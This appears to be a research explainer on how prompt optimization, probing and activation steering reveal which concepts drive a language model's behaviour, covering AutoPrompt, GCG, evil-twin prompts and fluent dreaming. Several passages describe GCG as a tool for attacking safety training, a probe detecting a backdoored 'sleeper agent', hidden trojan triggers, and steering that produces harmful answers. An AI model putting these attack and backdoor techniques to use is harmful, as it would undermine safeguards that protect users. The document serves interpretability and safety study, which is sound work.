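# Readable optimized prompts as evidence of which concepts steer a language model

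## What an optimized prompt, a steering vector and a probe can each show

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for input text that maximizes a chosen score when given to a language model, a program that predicts and produces text one piece at a time. The score can be anything a computer can measure, such as the probability that the model refuses to answer or the strength of a signal inside it. Engineers use these searches to get better answers, and safety researchers use them to find weaknesses. They are also useful in interpretability, the study of what models have learned, because a search for text that makes a model refuse can return a readable sentence that looks like a description of what the model refuses. Two other methods work directly on the model's internal numbers. Probing reads information from them, and activation steering changes them while the model runs.

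Suppose someone asks a model "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" and the model refuses. This is a harmless question about closing a computer program, but the model may have represented it as a request about violence, reacted to the word "kill" regardless of its meaning, or mistaken it for a question about attacking somebody else's computer. These explanations predict different behavior. If the word is the cause, the model should also refuse "How do I kill the lights?" but answer "How do I terminate a process?" The cause may also be something nobody would think to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, though it need not have a natural human description.

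### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the list at each position, computed from that list and the lists at earlier positions. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and in a mid-sized model it holds several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

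One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers take a direction, which is a vector in that space, to stand for a concept. They prefer directions to neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, because, as Barez and colleagues report, one neuron often responds to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common way to find many directions at once. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training balances the error in the rebuilt activation against a penalty for using many directions. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers label a latent, for instance as "weapons", by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label is a guess, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a latent labeled "weapons"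 can be inactive on "revolver" because a more specific latent is active instead.

A gradient measures how much a score would change if each input number shifted slightly. Computing it means working backwards through the layers, which requires the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is the average surprise of the text's tokens. A token's surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. If a model gives "kill" a probability of 0.02 after "How do I", then "the" 0.5 and "process" 0.1, the surprises are 3.91, 0.69 and 2.30 nats, which average 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 10, the same as if the model had picked each token from ten equally likely ones.

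Short texts have higher perplexity because the model has little context for predicting each token. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for ordinary 12-token extracts from a large text collection. That average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and a 12-token prompt with a perplexity of 121 is only one standard deviation above it.

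### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For the Python question, a researcher would collect activations from requests about violence and from other requests, train a probe to tell them apart, and apply it to the request the model refused. If the probe classifies that request as violent and is also accurate on held-out requests, the activation contains information that separates violent requests from others.

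Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe can show that a representation correlates with a property without showing whether the model uses that property in its predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a toy network that takes three numbers and has three internal units. One unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds a copy of the third number. The output copies the unit with the full sum and does not depend on the other two. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the partial sum, 5, perfectly, but replacing it with 100 would leave the output at 9.

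A probe can also detect a different property from the one it was trained to detect. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe predicted a concept that was absent from the activations by using a correlated feature, and its accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) as the correlation grew. If most of the violent requests in the training set contain "kill", a probe trained to detect violence may detect that word instead.

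Even a very accurate probe may not show which concept it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its input. The experimenters built a detector from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The experimenters explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This makes the trigger easier to detect but does not show which concept the detector had found. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model.

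### What steering shows

Activation steering is such an intervention. The usual recipe needs two groups of prompts, say requests about violence (A) and matched requests about peaceful subjects (B). The difference-of-means direction at a given layer is

v = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B)

and steering replaces each activation h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. With two dimensions in place of thousands, if group A averages (3, 1) and group B averages (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). Adding v to an activation of (1.2, 0.7) gives (3.2, 0.7). A researcher can also remove the direction altogether by subtracting the part of h that lies along v, which leaves (0, 0.7).

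If removing the violence direction makes the model answer the Python question, then changing that direction changes behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. The result still does not identify the concept. The model tends to refuse requests about violence, so the direction may represent a general tendency to refuse, either alongside or instead of anything about violence. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can do more than its origin suggests. The researchers trained a model on insecure computer code and computed the mean difference in activations between it and the original model on the same coding prompts. Adding that vector to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request that they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code.

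A steering vector computed as an average of activation differences can also hide how much those differences vary between examples. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the individual differences point the same way as their mean. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard vector shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs.

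The length of a steering vector also matters. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, warn that strong steering can push activations outside the range that the target behaviour naturally produces. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this effect in two models. They gave the models prompts with scrambled worked examples, then steered a Qwen model towards past-tense conversion and a Llama model towards translation into Spanish, the correct tasks. The steering vector was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change in activations that correct examples produced. At full length, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. When shortened to the length of the natural change, they produced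 less than 2%. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length as the intended one, including one built for a different task, worked at least as well.

These figures come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, but they show that successful steering need not recreate anything the model does unaided. The same paper also reports an edit that does recreate something the model does unaided. Shih and colleagues trained a model to keep a running record of a position as moves came in, then changed one hidden bit of that record without changing the visible text. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. This is strong evidence because the researchers could predict a different result for each next move, and the model usually produced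 it. Most everyday concepts, including violence, lack rules precise enough for such predictions.

### Three kinds of prompt search

Token-swap search replaces one token at a time. It starts from a text, which may be random, uses gradients to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a batch of candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. It needs the model's weights, and can score candidates by an output or an internal activation. AutoPrompt (2020) and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG (2023), are the best-known examples. A few related methods don't use gradients. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes one called BEAST, which extends a prompt with tokens to which the model assigns high probability and only needs to run the model forwards.

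Unconstrained token swaps usually produce gibberish. Readable text makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and the score doesn't reward readability. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports the same problem for prompts that target a persona direction. The usual remedy is a fluency penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the prompt's cross-entropy from its score. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues, keeps several prompts, each with a different penalty strength. The search still needs the target model's weights and gradients, and a language model to compute the cross-entropy. This can be the target model or another model with the same tokenizer.

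In LLM-written prompt search, a language model proposes prompts in ordinary language, receives their scores and revises them. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) gives an example for school mathematics problems. The first prompt is "Let's think step by step", a later one is "Plan your steps carefully", and by the fifth revision the prompt includes an instruction to pay attention to "even the most minuscule details". This kind of search requires only the ability to run the target model and score its answers, not access to its weights, so it also works on commercial models that are available only through an interface. However, according to *ContextBench* (2025), such methods cannot directly excite a chosen internal activation. A researcher with access to the model's internals could report the activation to the writing model as a score, but the writing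 model would have to revise by trial and error, without a gradient to show which words are worth changing.

### Sufficiency and reliance

An optimized prompt that works proves that some input is sufficient for an effect, whichever search produced it. The claim that a model relies on a concept is stronger. If the model relies on the concept of violence when it refuses, then its refusals of ordinary requests, such as the Python question, go through that concept and would change if the concept were absent. If a search finds that the sentence "I want to hurt someone" causes a refusal, this confirms one route to refusal, but the model may have refused the Python question by a different route.

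This problem arose earlier in image research, where researchers had long used optimized pictures to show what a unit in a network responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responded to feathers in ordinary photographs but whose optimized picture showed a doughnut. They added a small classifier that could tell photographs from optimized pictures and switch between two pathways. Doing this to every unit in a network's last layer lowered its accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then examined an unmodified network and found that it also processed the two kinds of picture along different paths. In the first two thirds of its layers, an optimized picture of a class and a photograph of that class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of two different classes.

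The same paper also makes this point mathematically. Suppose we know which inputs make a unit respond most and least, and how strongly it responds to each. For very broad families of functions, including neural networks, there is always another function with the same two extremes that behaves quite differently in between. So no rule is guaranteed to predict correctly even whether the response to a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often optimized inputs mislead in practice.

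For text, the evidence is more mixed. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find garbled prompts that led a model to much the same continuations as ordinary sentences. Probes that read only a few neurons told the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy, while probes comparing ordinary prompts with other ordinary prompts stayed near chance. The researchers then zeroed the neurons that best separated the two kinds, expecting this to disrupt the garbled prompts more. It disrupted both about equally in most layers, so in those layers the garbled prompts did not depend more heavily on these neurons than the ordinary ones did.

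Combining the methods helps because they fail in different ways. But even removing a concept does not conclusively show whether the model relies on it. If the model still refuses after a researcher removes the violence direction, it may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

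### Predictable, readable and true

A fluency penalty lowers a prompt's cross-entropy, but this doesn't guarantee that the prompt is readable, and even a readable prompt may not explain the model's behaviour. Cross-entropy measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, which only partly overlaps with how hard it is for a person to understand. A meaningless phrase repeated ten times has low cross-entropy because the model can predict the later repetitions from the first few. "My aunt's porcupine files its taxes in Latvian" is surprising at nearly every word, yet anyone can read it.

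A prompt's readability is little evidence that the explanation it suggests is true. The mathematics prompts above are clear, and they suggest that the model does better when told to be careful. But the later prompts are also longer than the earlier ones and contain more words about planning, so a higher score would not show which difference was responsible. Barez and colleagues complain that their field pays more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful to the model's workings, which rewards persuasive explanations. A readable prompt is especially prone to this problem because readers will supply a reason for it without being asked.

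### Four checks

Four checks help to separate a prompt that names a concept from one that merely works.

1. Does the effect hold on new inputs? A search can exploit accidents in the examples it was scored on.
2. Does it survive paraphrase? If the concept is doing the work, other words for the same thing should do it too.
3. Does it vanish when the relevant phrase is deleted? The words that catch a reader's eye may be idle. In one garbled prompt that Melamed and colleagues took apart, deleting the final full stop changed the model's output about six times as much as deleting any word. Full stops also mattered a good deal in ordinary prompts, so the fair comparison is with deleting other parts of the same text.
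4. Does the prompt move the expected internal direction? This means running the prompt, measuring how far the activation lies along the direction, and comparing the result with that of a neutral prompt. The answer is only as good as the evidence for what the direction stands for.

In a hypothetical example, a search for a sentence that makes a model refuse harmless requests returns "The following question mentions a weapon." When this sentence is placed before 20 new requests about cooking and software, the model refuses 18 of them, compared with one without it. Deleting "mentions a weapon" brings the count back to one, while deleting "following" leaves it at 17, so the effect depends on the phrase about weapons. But "The next request is about a firearm" and three similar sentences produce only two or three refusals each. The original sentence also moves the activation no further than "The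 following question mentions a garden" along a direction that separates requests about weapons from other requests. These last two results remove most of the support for the obvious reading, that the model refuses because it has recognized talk of weapons. It seems to be responding to those particular words, perhaps because something like them appeared in its safety training.

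## AutoPrompt and its successors: prompts that work but cannot be read

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but replacing one word with another, such as "warm" with "hot", is not a small change. Testing every possible replacement is slow, because a vocabulary often holds 50,000 tokens and each test requires running the model. Token-swap algorithms therefore use the gradient to estimate which replacements will help, and run the model only on the most promising ones.

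### How the search picks a replacement

The program first writes each token in the prompt as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix picks out the token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the token enters the first layer. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token, e_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap is

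change in score ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the score as a straight slope and ignores any curve. Because g · e_a is the same for every candidate, the program can rank the whole vocabulary by g · e_b, and a single matrix multiplication gives all those values at once. It keeps the top few tokens as a shortlist, puts each of them into the prompt, runs the model forwards to get the real score, and keeps the winner.

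Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the prompt is "The soup was warm". The score measures how likely the model is to write praise in the next sentence. Each word's embedding is a single number x, and the score is 4x − x². The slope is 4 − 2x, which is 2 at "warm", where x = 1.

| Word | One-hot vector | Embedding | Estimated change | Real score | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
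| warm (current) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| hot | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | +2 | 4 | +1 |
| scalding | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | +6 | 0 | −3 |

The estimate ranks "scalding" first, although it is the worst of the three words. If the shortlist holds two words, forward passes show that "hot" scores better, and the search switches to it. If the shortlist holds only one, the search tests "scalding", the score falls, and the prompt keeps "warm" without "hot" being tested. A word's absence from an optimized prompt is therefore weak evidence that it would not have worked, since the search may never have tried it.

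The error arises because "scalding" is far from "warm", and a slope measured at one point predicts distant points poorly. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to reduce this error by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. In the soup example, the slopes at the three words are 2, 0 and −4. Their average, −0.67, correctly ranks "hot" above "scalding" but wrongly ranks "warm" above "hot". In the paper's experiments, averaging worked better than using the gradient at the current token alone.

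### AutoPrompt and GCG

The swap estimate goes back at least to HotFlip, a 2018 algorithm for finding small edits that cause a text classifier to make mistakes. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to study what BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks in text, had learned before anyone adapted them to a particular task. A prompt adds nothing to the model, unlike a probe, which adds a trained classifier that may learn the task by itself.

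For film reviews, the researchers placed the same few "trigger" tokens after every review, followed by a blank. They compared the model's probabilities for filling the blank with words associated with good reviews, such as "marvelous", and with bad ones, such as "worse". With the optimized triggers, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt and 88.8% for a linear probe. The best triggers were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which do not form a sentence, although two of the words belong in film reviews and "totally" leads naturally into an adjective.

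AutoPrompt also retrieved more facts from BERT than handwritten prompts did. The task was to complete a fact given its subject and relation, such as the instrument a particular musician plays. BERT's top prediction was correct 43.3% of the time with optimized prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. To keep the search from putting answers in the prompts, the researchers barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data. They treat the results as a lower bound on the facts a model contains. This is sound, because if a prompt brings out a fact that it does not itself include, the model must contain that fact.

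It is harder to tell what the prompt makes the model do. In another test, BERT received a sentence stating a fact and had to complete a second statement of the same fact. It scored 90.7%. The researchers then replaced the correct answer in each sentence with a random alternative, so that an actor born in Yokohama was now born in Yorkshire, and optimized new prompts on the altered data. BERT's score fell to 56.4%, while a conventional system built to extract facts from sentences stayed at about 58%. Much of BERT's original score had come from facts it had already learned, not from reading the sentence. Shin and colleagues also found that when one answer was much more common than the others in the training data, the prompts often just made that answer more likely.

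GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, changes one step of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses a position in the prompt and then looks for the best token to put there, whereas GCG shortlists tokens for every position, tests a random sample from all the shortlists, and makes the single best swap. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that this seemingly minor change improves results substantially with the same amount of computation. Zou and colleagues designed GCG to test whether safety training could withstand attack, but the algorithm works with any score that has a gradient. EPO, the search with a range of fluency penalties, belongs to the same family.

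Two other successors differ more from AutoPrompt. ARCA, by Jones and colleagues, searches for a prompt and its output together, so an auditor can look for pairs with a given property, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a set of vectors that can move freely and rounds each one to the nearest token embedding before every run of the model. It computes the gradient for the rounded prompt but applies it to the unrounded vectors, so small steps add up until a vector is closest to a different token's embedding. Researchers still use PEZ as a baseline, for instance in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

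PEZ prompts mix real words with gibberish. For one photograph, the prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the picture. Wen and colleagues also used one model to optimize prompts for judging film reviews, then tried the prompts on four larger models. Adding a fluency penalty raised accuracy on all four, but by at most 2.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard errors.

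### Prompts that read as one task and perform another

Many engineers skip the rounding used in PEZ and feed optimized vectors straight into the model. Such a continuous prompt has no text, but one can "translate" it by listing the token nearest to each vector. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether this translation describes what the prompt does.

They trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, adding a penalty that pulled each vector towards the corresponding word of a text chosen in advance. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random passages from a large text collection. On four of the five tasks, the trained prompts lost on average about 2% of their accuracy or less, while their translations matched the chosen texts almost word for word. The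 fifth task was slightly harder. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, yet its translation was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated film reviews, and its translation was a line of computer code.

The researchers then chose texts that really did describe the tasks. This gave no advantage: the average loss of accuracy was again about 1.5%.

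This is possible because infinitely many vectors lie closer to the embedding of "fact" than to any other embedding, and all of them translate as "fact". The model's output depends on the exact vector, so the search can move among them to improve accuracy without changing the translation. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy, perhaps because deeper networks can respond more strongly to small differences in their input.

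This result doesn't apply directly to AutoPrompt or GCG, because token-swap searches like these score the text they return, whereas the model never receives the words in a translated continuous prompt. The result is still a warning about searches that reward both usefulness and readability. Khashabi and colleagues point out that such a search, if it works through continuous vectors, can meet the two goals separately and produce text that reads well but has no bearing on the task.

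### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked whether a prompt must make sense to people in order to work. They took ordinary prompts and searched for garbled ones with nearly the same effect on the model.

To measure "nearly the same", they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Any prompt gives each possible reply d a probability. For an original prompt p* and a substitute p, the divergence is

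KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where the average runs over replies that the model produces in response to p*. It is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability. For example, if p* leads to "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, while p makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats.

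The researchers sampled 100 replies to each original prompt from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on p, so minimizing the divergence means finding the prompt that makes those 100 replies most probable. They ran GCG on this objective for 100 prompts. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt. GCG's prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 54% of cases when GCG started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% when it started from GPT-4's guess.

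One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The optimized prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a divergence of 3.7. A typical reply was therefore about 40 times less probable under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 270 million times less probable under GPT-4's suggestion. These ratios are for whole replies, in which small differences at each token add up.

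The example also suggests why the garbled prompt scored better. It kept "aerate soil" and "ways", and it included "két", Hungarian for "two", a detail missing from GPT-4's question. GPT-4's version also turned an instruction into a personal question, which would change the opening and tone of many replies. KL divergence counts such differences as fully as differences in subject, so a low value doesn't mean the model "understood" a prompt better.

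The researchers tried two ways of making the twins more readable. A fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but produced a worse match than the plain search on about 70% of prompts. Restricting the search to tokens found in English text removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and made no statistically significant difference. Neither result is surprising, because a restriction can never raise the best achievable score and can help only by making the search easier. But the second result means that the search could do just as well without the foreign fragments and odd symbols.

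The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 scored how well each reply answered the original prompt, on a scale from 1 to 3. On Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, 71 of the 100 twins got the top score, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the 14 models on which fewer than half did. In a separate test on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, twins found on larger models transferred to smaller ones much better than twins found on smaller models transferred to larger ones. A string that exploited an accident in one model's weights should not transfer so widely. The twins probably transfer partly because fragments such as "aerate soil" have the same meaning across models.

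### What happens inside the model

A model may process a garbled prompt and an ordinary one differently even when both produce the same reply. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared five-token AutoPrompt strings with handwritten prompts for retrieving facts from two models in Meta's OPT family. In the larger model, the AutoPrompt strings retrieved the correct fact 46.1% of the time and the handwritten prompts 28.8%, even though the AutoPrompt strings had an average perplexity of about 30,000 and the handwritten prompts about 400.

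The researchers then recorded which units in the models' feed-forward layers each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. Handwritten prompts that activated similar units tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 in the larger model. This correlation fell to 0.13 between handwritten and AutoPrompt prompts.

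Kervadec and colleagues also looked for units that were typical of one type of prompt. Those typical of handwritten prompts responded mostly to well-formed words. In the smaller model, those typical of AutoPrompt strings often responded to programming terms and stray symbols. The researchers tentatively conclude that the models process garbled prompts through a less linguistic pathway. However, only four units in each model counted as typical of AutoPrompt strings, and in the larger model these responded to many more ordinary words. The models also gave different answers to the two types of prompt much of the time, so some of the difference in activations may reflect the answers rather than how the models processed the prompts.

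The strings AutoPrompt finds depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers ran it on untrained copies of the larger model, the resulting prompts had zero accuracy in nearly every case.

The twin method removes the difference in answers by matching each garbled prompt to an ordinary one with much the same output. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues applied it to 17 open models from five families, none with more than 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, giving it a vocabulary of whole words so that its garbled prompts would contain no word fragments. They discarded any pair of prompts with a KL divergence above 10.

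To find out which tokens were responsible for the effect, they removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. Usually one token mattered far more than the rest. It was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end. Nouns were the largest group among the remaining tokens. Both patterns also held for ordinary prompts. The table shows the three most influential tokens in two pairs, with the divergence caused by removing each.

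| Ordinary prompt | Most influential tokens in it | Most influential tokens in its garbled twin |
|---|---|---|
| Bob proudly shows a picture he has just printed | full stop (17.8), "Bob" (1.1), "picture" (0.9) | exclamation mark (14.0), "Timothy" (2.6), "Pete" (0.7) |
| A request for a web address for a book recommendation site | full stop (4.0), "Construct" (2.0), "book" (1.7) | closing punctuation (3.7), "URL" (2.7), a colon with asterisks (0.8) |

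The first twin also contains "display", "colours" and "page", which a reader would connect with the printed picture, but none of them is among the three most influential tokens. In the second twin, the most influential word is "URL", which means much the same as "web address".

Garbled prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data than ordinary prompts did, and their tokens were spread more evenly across the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means that every token appears equally often, garbled prompts scored 0.90 in the story model and 0.93 in Pythia, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow. If so, a rare word may appear in an optimized prompt because of how the search works, not because of what the word means.

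Besides probing the activations and zeroing neurons, the researchers converted the last token's activation at every layer into a prediction of the next token for both prompts in each pair. In models trained to follow instructions, the two predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, which have had no such training, the predictions differed more from the start. This is consistent with models reaching the same prediction in two different ways, but doesn't prove it, because the conversion uses a step designed for the final layer and may misrepresent the earlier ones. Together, the experiments give good evidence that models represent garbled prompts differently, and much weaker evidence that they have a separate mechanism for processing them.

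### One behaviour, many strings

A 2023 competition tested whether a search can recover the known cause of a language model's output. As Maloyan and colleagues describe, the organizers trained 1,000 hidden triggers into a model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organizers scored each entry on whether its triggers produced the target texts and how closely their wording matched the hidden triggers.

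Contestants found it much easier to produce the targets than to recover the triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the hidden wording, roughly what one could get by picking random sentences similar to the known examples. The searches had found other inputs that led to the same outputs. Even when such an input worked reliably, it did not describe what the organizers had planted.

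Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, give an idea of how many such inputs there are. They used a variant of GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary passage. After deleting the tokens that made no difference, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. On average, a token had 303 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. An average prompt therefore has more than 2,000 neighbours that differ from it by only one token and produce the same continuation. A minority of tokens account for most of these substitutes, and half of all tokens had 15 or fewer.

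A search returns one string from this large set, and which one depends on the starting text and on random choices during the search. That string alone cannot identify the concept responsible for the behaviour, because other strings in the set would suggest other concepts. This is also true of a readable sentence, which the search selected because of the fluency penalty and not because the model has any special connection with it.

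### Meaning in garbled prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues nevertheless argue that garbled prompts are less opaque than they look. They found that about a fifth of the tokens can be removed, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. Others are fillers, which must be there but can be almost anything. The rest are key tokens, which can be replaced only by a few others, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token is nearly impossible to replace, and it usually forms a natural pair with the first word of the continuation.

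Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. One garbled prompt contained "Phoenix" and led to a phrase about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", the continuation named Canada instead. This is better evidence of meaning than the presence of a recognizable word, because the change in output follows from the meaning of the replacement. But this is only a tendency. About 3% of all replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original token.

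The researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important, and these were harder to replace, with a median of 2 substitutes compared with 15 for the others. They had already seen the continuation when they marked the tokens, so the result shows that people can explain a garbled prompt afterwards, not that they could predict its effect.

Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a special "unknown" token, and found that this usually disrupted garbled prompts more than ordinary ones. They concluded that garbled prompts depend on all their tokens, including the apparently meaningless ones. The two findings are compatible. A filler token has to be there, so replacing it with a marker that the model rarely sees may do damage even though hundreds of other tokens would work. Most substitutes in the later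 experiment also disrupted the continuation, but some did not, which the earlier test could not show.

Ordinary prompts were surprisingly similar to garbled ones. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in a natural passage without changing the continuation, and what remained often looked like a telegram or a list. Shuffling the tokens ruined both kinds of prompt. Garbled prompts may therefore be an exaggerated case of how models treat all text, where a few words and the ending mostly determine the continuation.

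This suggests that researchers can learn more from token-swap search by running it many times, testing which tokens are hard to replace, and looking for a meaning that recurs in different words. If one string depends on "URL", another on "link" and a third on "website", together they are much stronger evidence of a shared concept than any one of them alone. Even then, the concept may only be the subject of the output. Both studies of twins searched for prompts that reproduce a particular text, and a prompt that produces a sentence about Arizona can be expected to mention Phoenix. Refusals are different, because models refuse requests on many subjects in much the same words, so the wording of a refusal reveals little about what triggered it.

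## Fluent dreaming: searching for readable text that excites a neuron

A search can aim to raise the activation of a single neuron rather than reproduce a particular text, so the prompt has no target wording to copy. Researchers call this kind of search feature visualization, or "dreaming", and first developed it for networks that recognize objects in pictures.

### Why text was harder than pictures

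In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from an image of random noise and altered it step by step towards what a network classified as a banana. This worked poorly until they required the image to share simple properties with natural pictures, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The method also exposed an error in one network, whose images of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because every dumbbell in its training images appeared with one.

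The alternative is to look through real photographs for those that excite a neuron most. But if every dumbbell in the collection appears with an arm, you cannot tell from the photographs which of the two the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends optimized images for this reason, but warns that one image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, one optimized image suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the researchers made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

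The same article describes a trade-off that also applies to text. Without any constraint, the search produces noise that excites the neuron, but a person can learn little from it. A strong constraint produces realistic images but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint.

Gradual changes are harder to make in text than in images. A pixel can pass smoothly from green to red, but Bäuerle and Wexler point out that there are no words between "green" and "red". A program can change a word's embedding gradually, but it may end up with a vector that is far from every real token. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used Gumbel-softmax, which gives the model a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually sharpens it until one token dominates. On an early model that linked language and pictures, the resulting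 phrases excited neurons more than the best phrases from a simple search of a text collection.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried the method on BERT in *What does BERT dream of?* and found it much less reliable. In one sentence, "hands" would have excited the chosen neuron more than any other word, but the search gave it little weight and then eliminated it, leaving only three word fragments that all worked badly. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient could not guide the search toward "for". Each run started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most excited the neuron, but the search often failed to match that sentence's activation.

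Token-swap search avoids mixtures by testing real tokens. EPO, which Thompson and colleagues built on GCG, adds a preference for predictable text.

### The fluency objective

EPO gives each prompt t the score

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

where f(t) is the quantity to maximize, such as a neuron's activation, H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the fluency penalty. With λ = 0 only the activation matters. With λ = 2, a prompt that is one nat per token less predictable than another must excite the neuron by two more units to score equally well.

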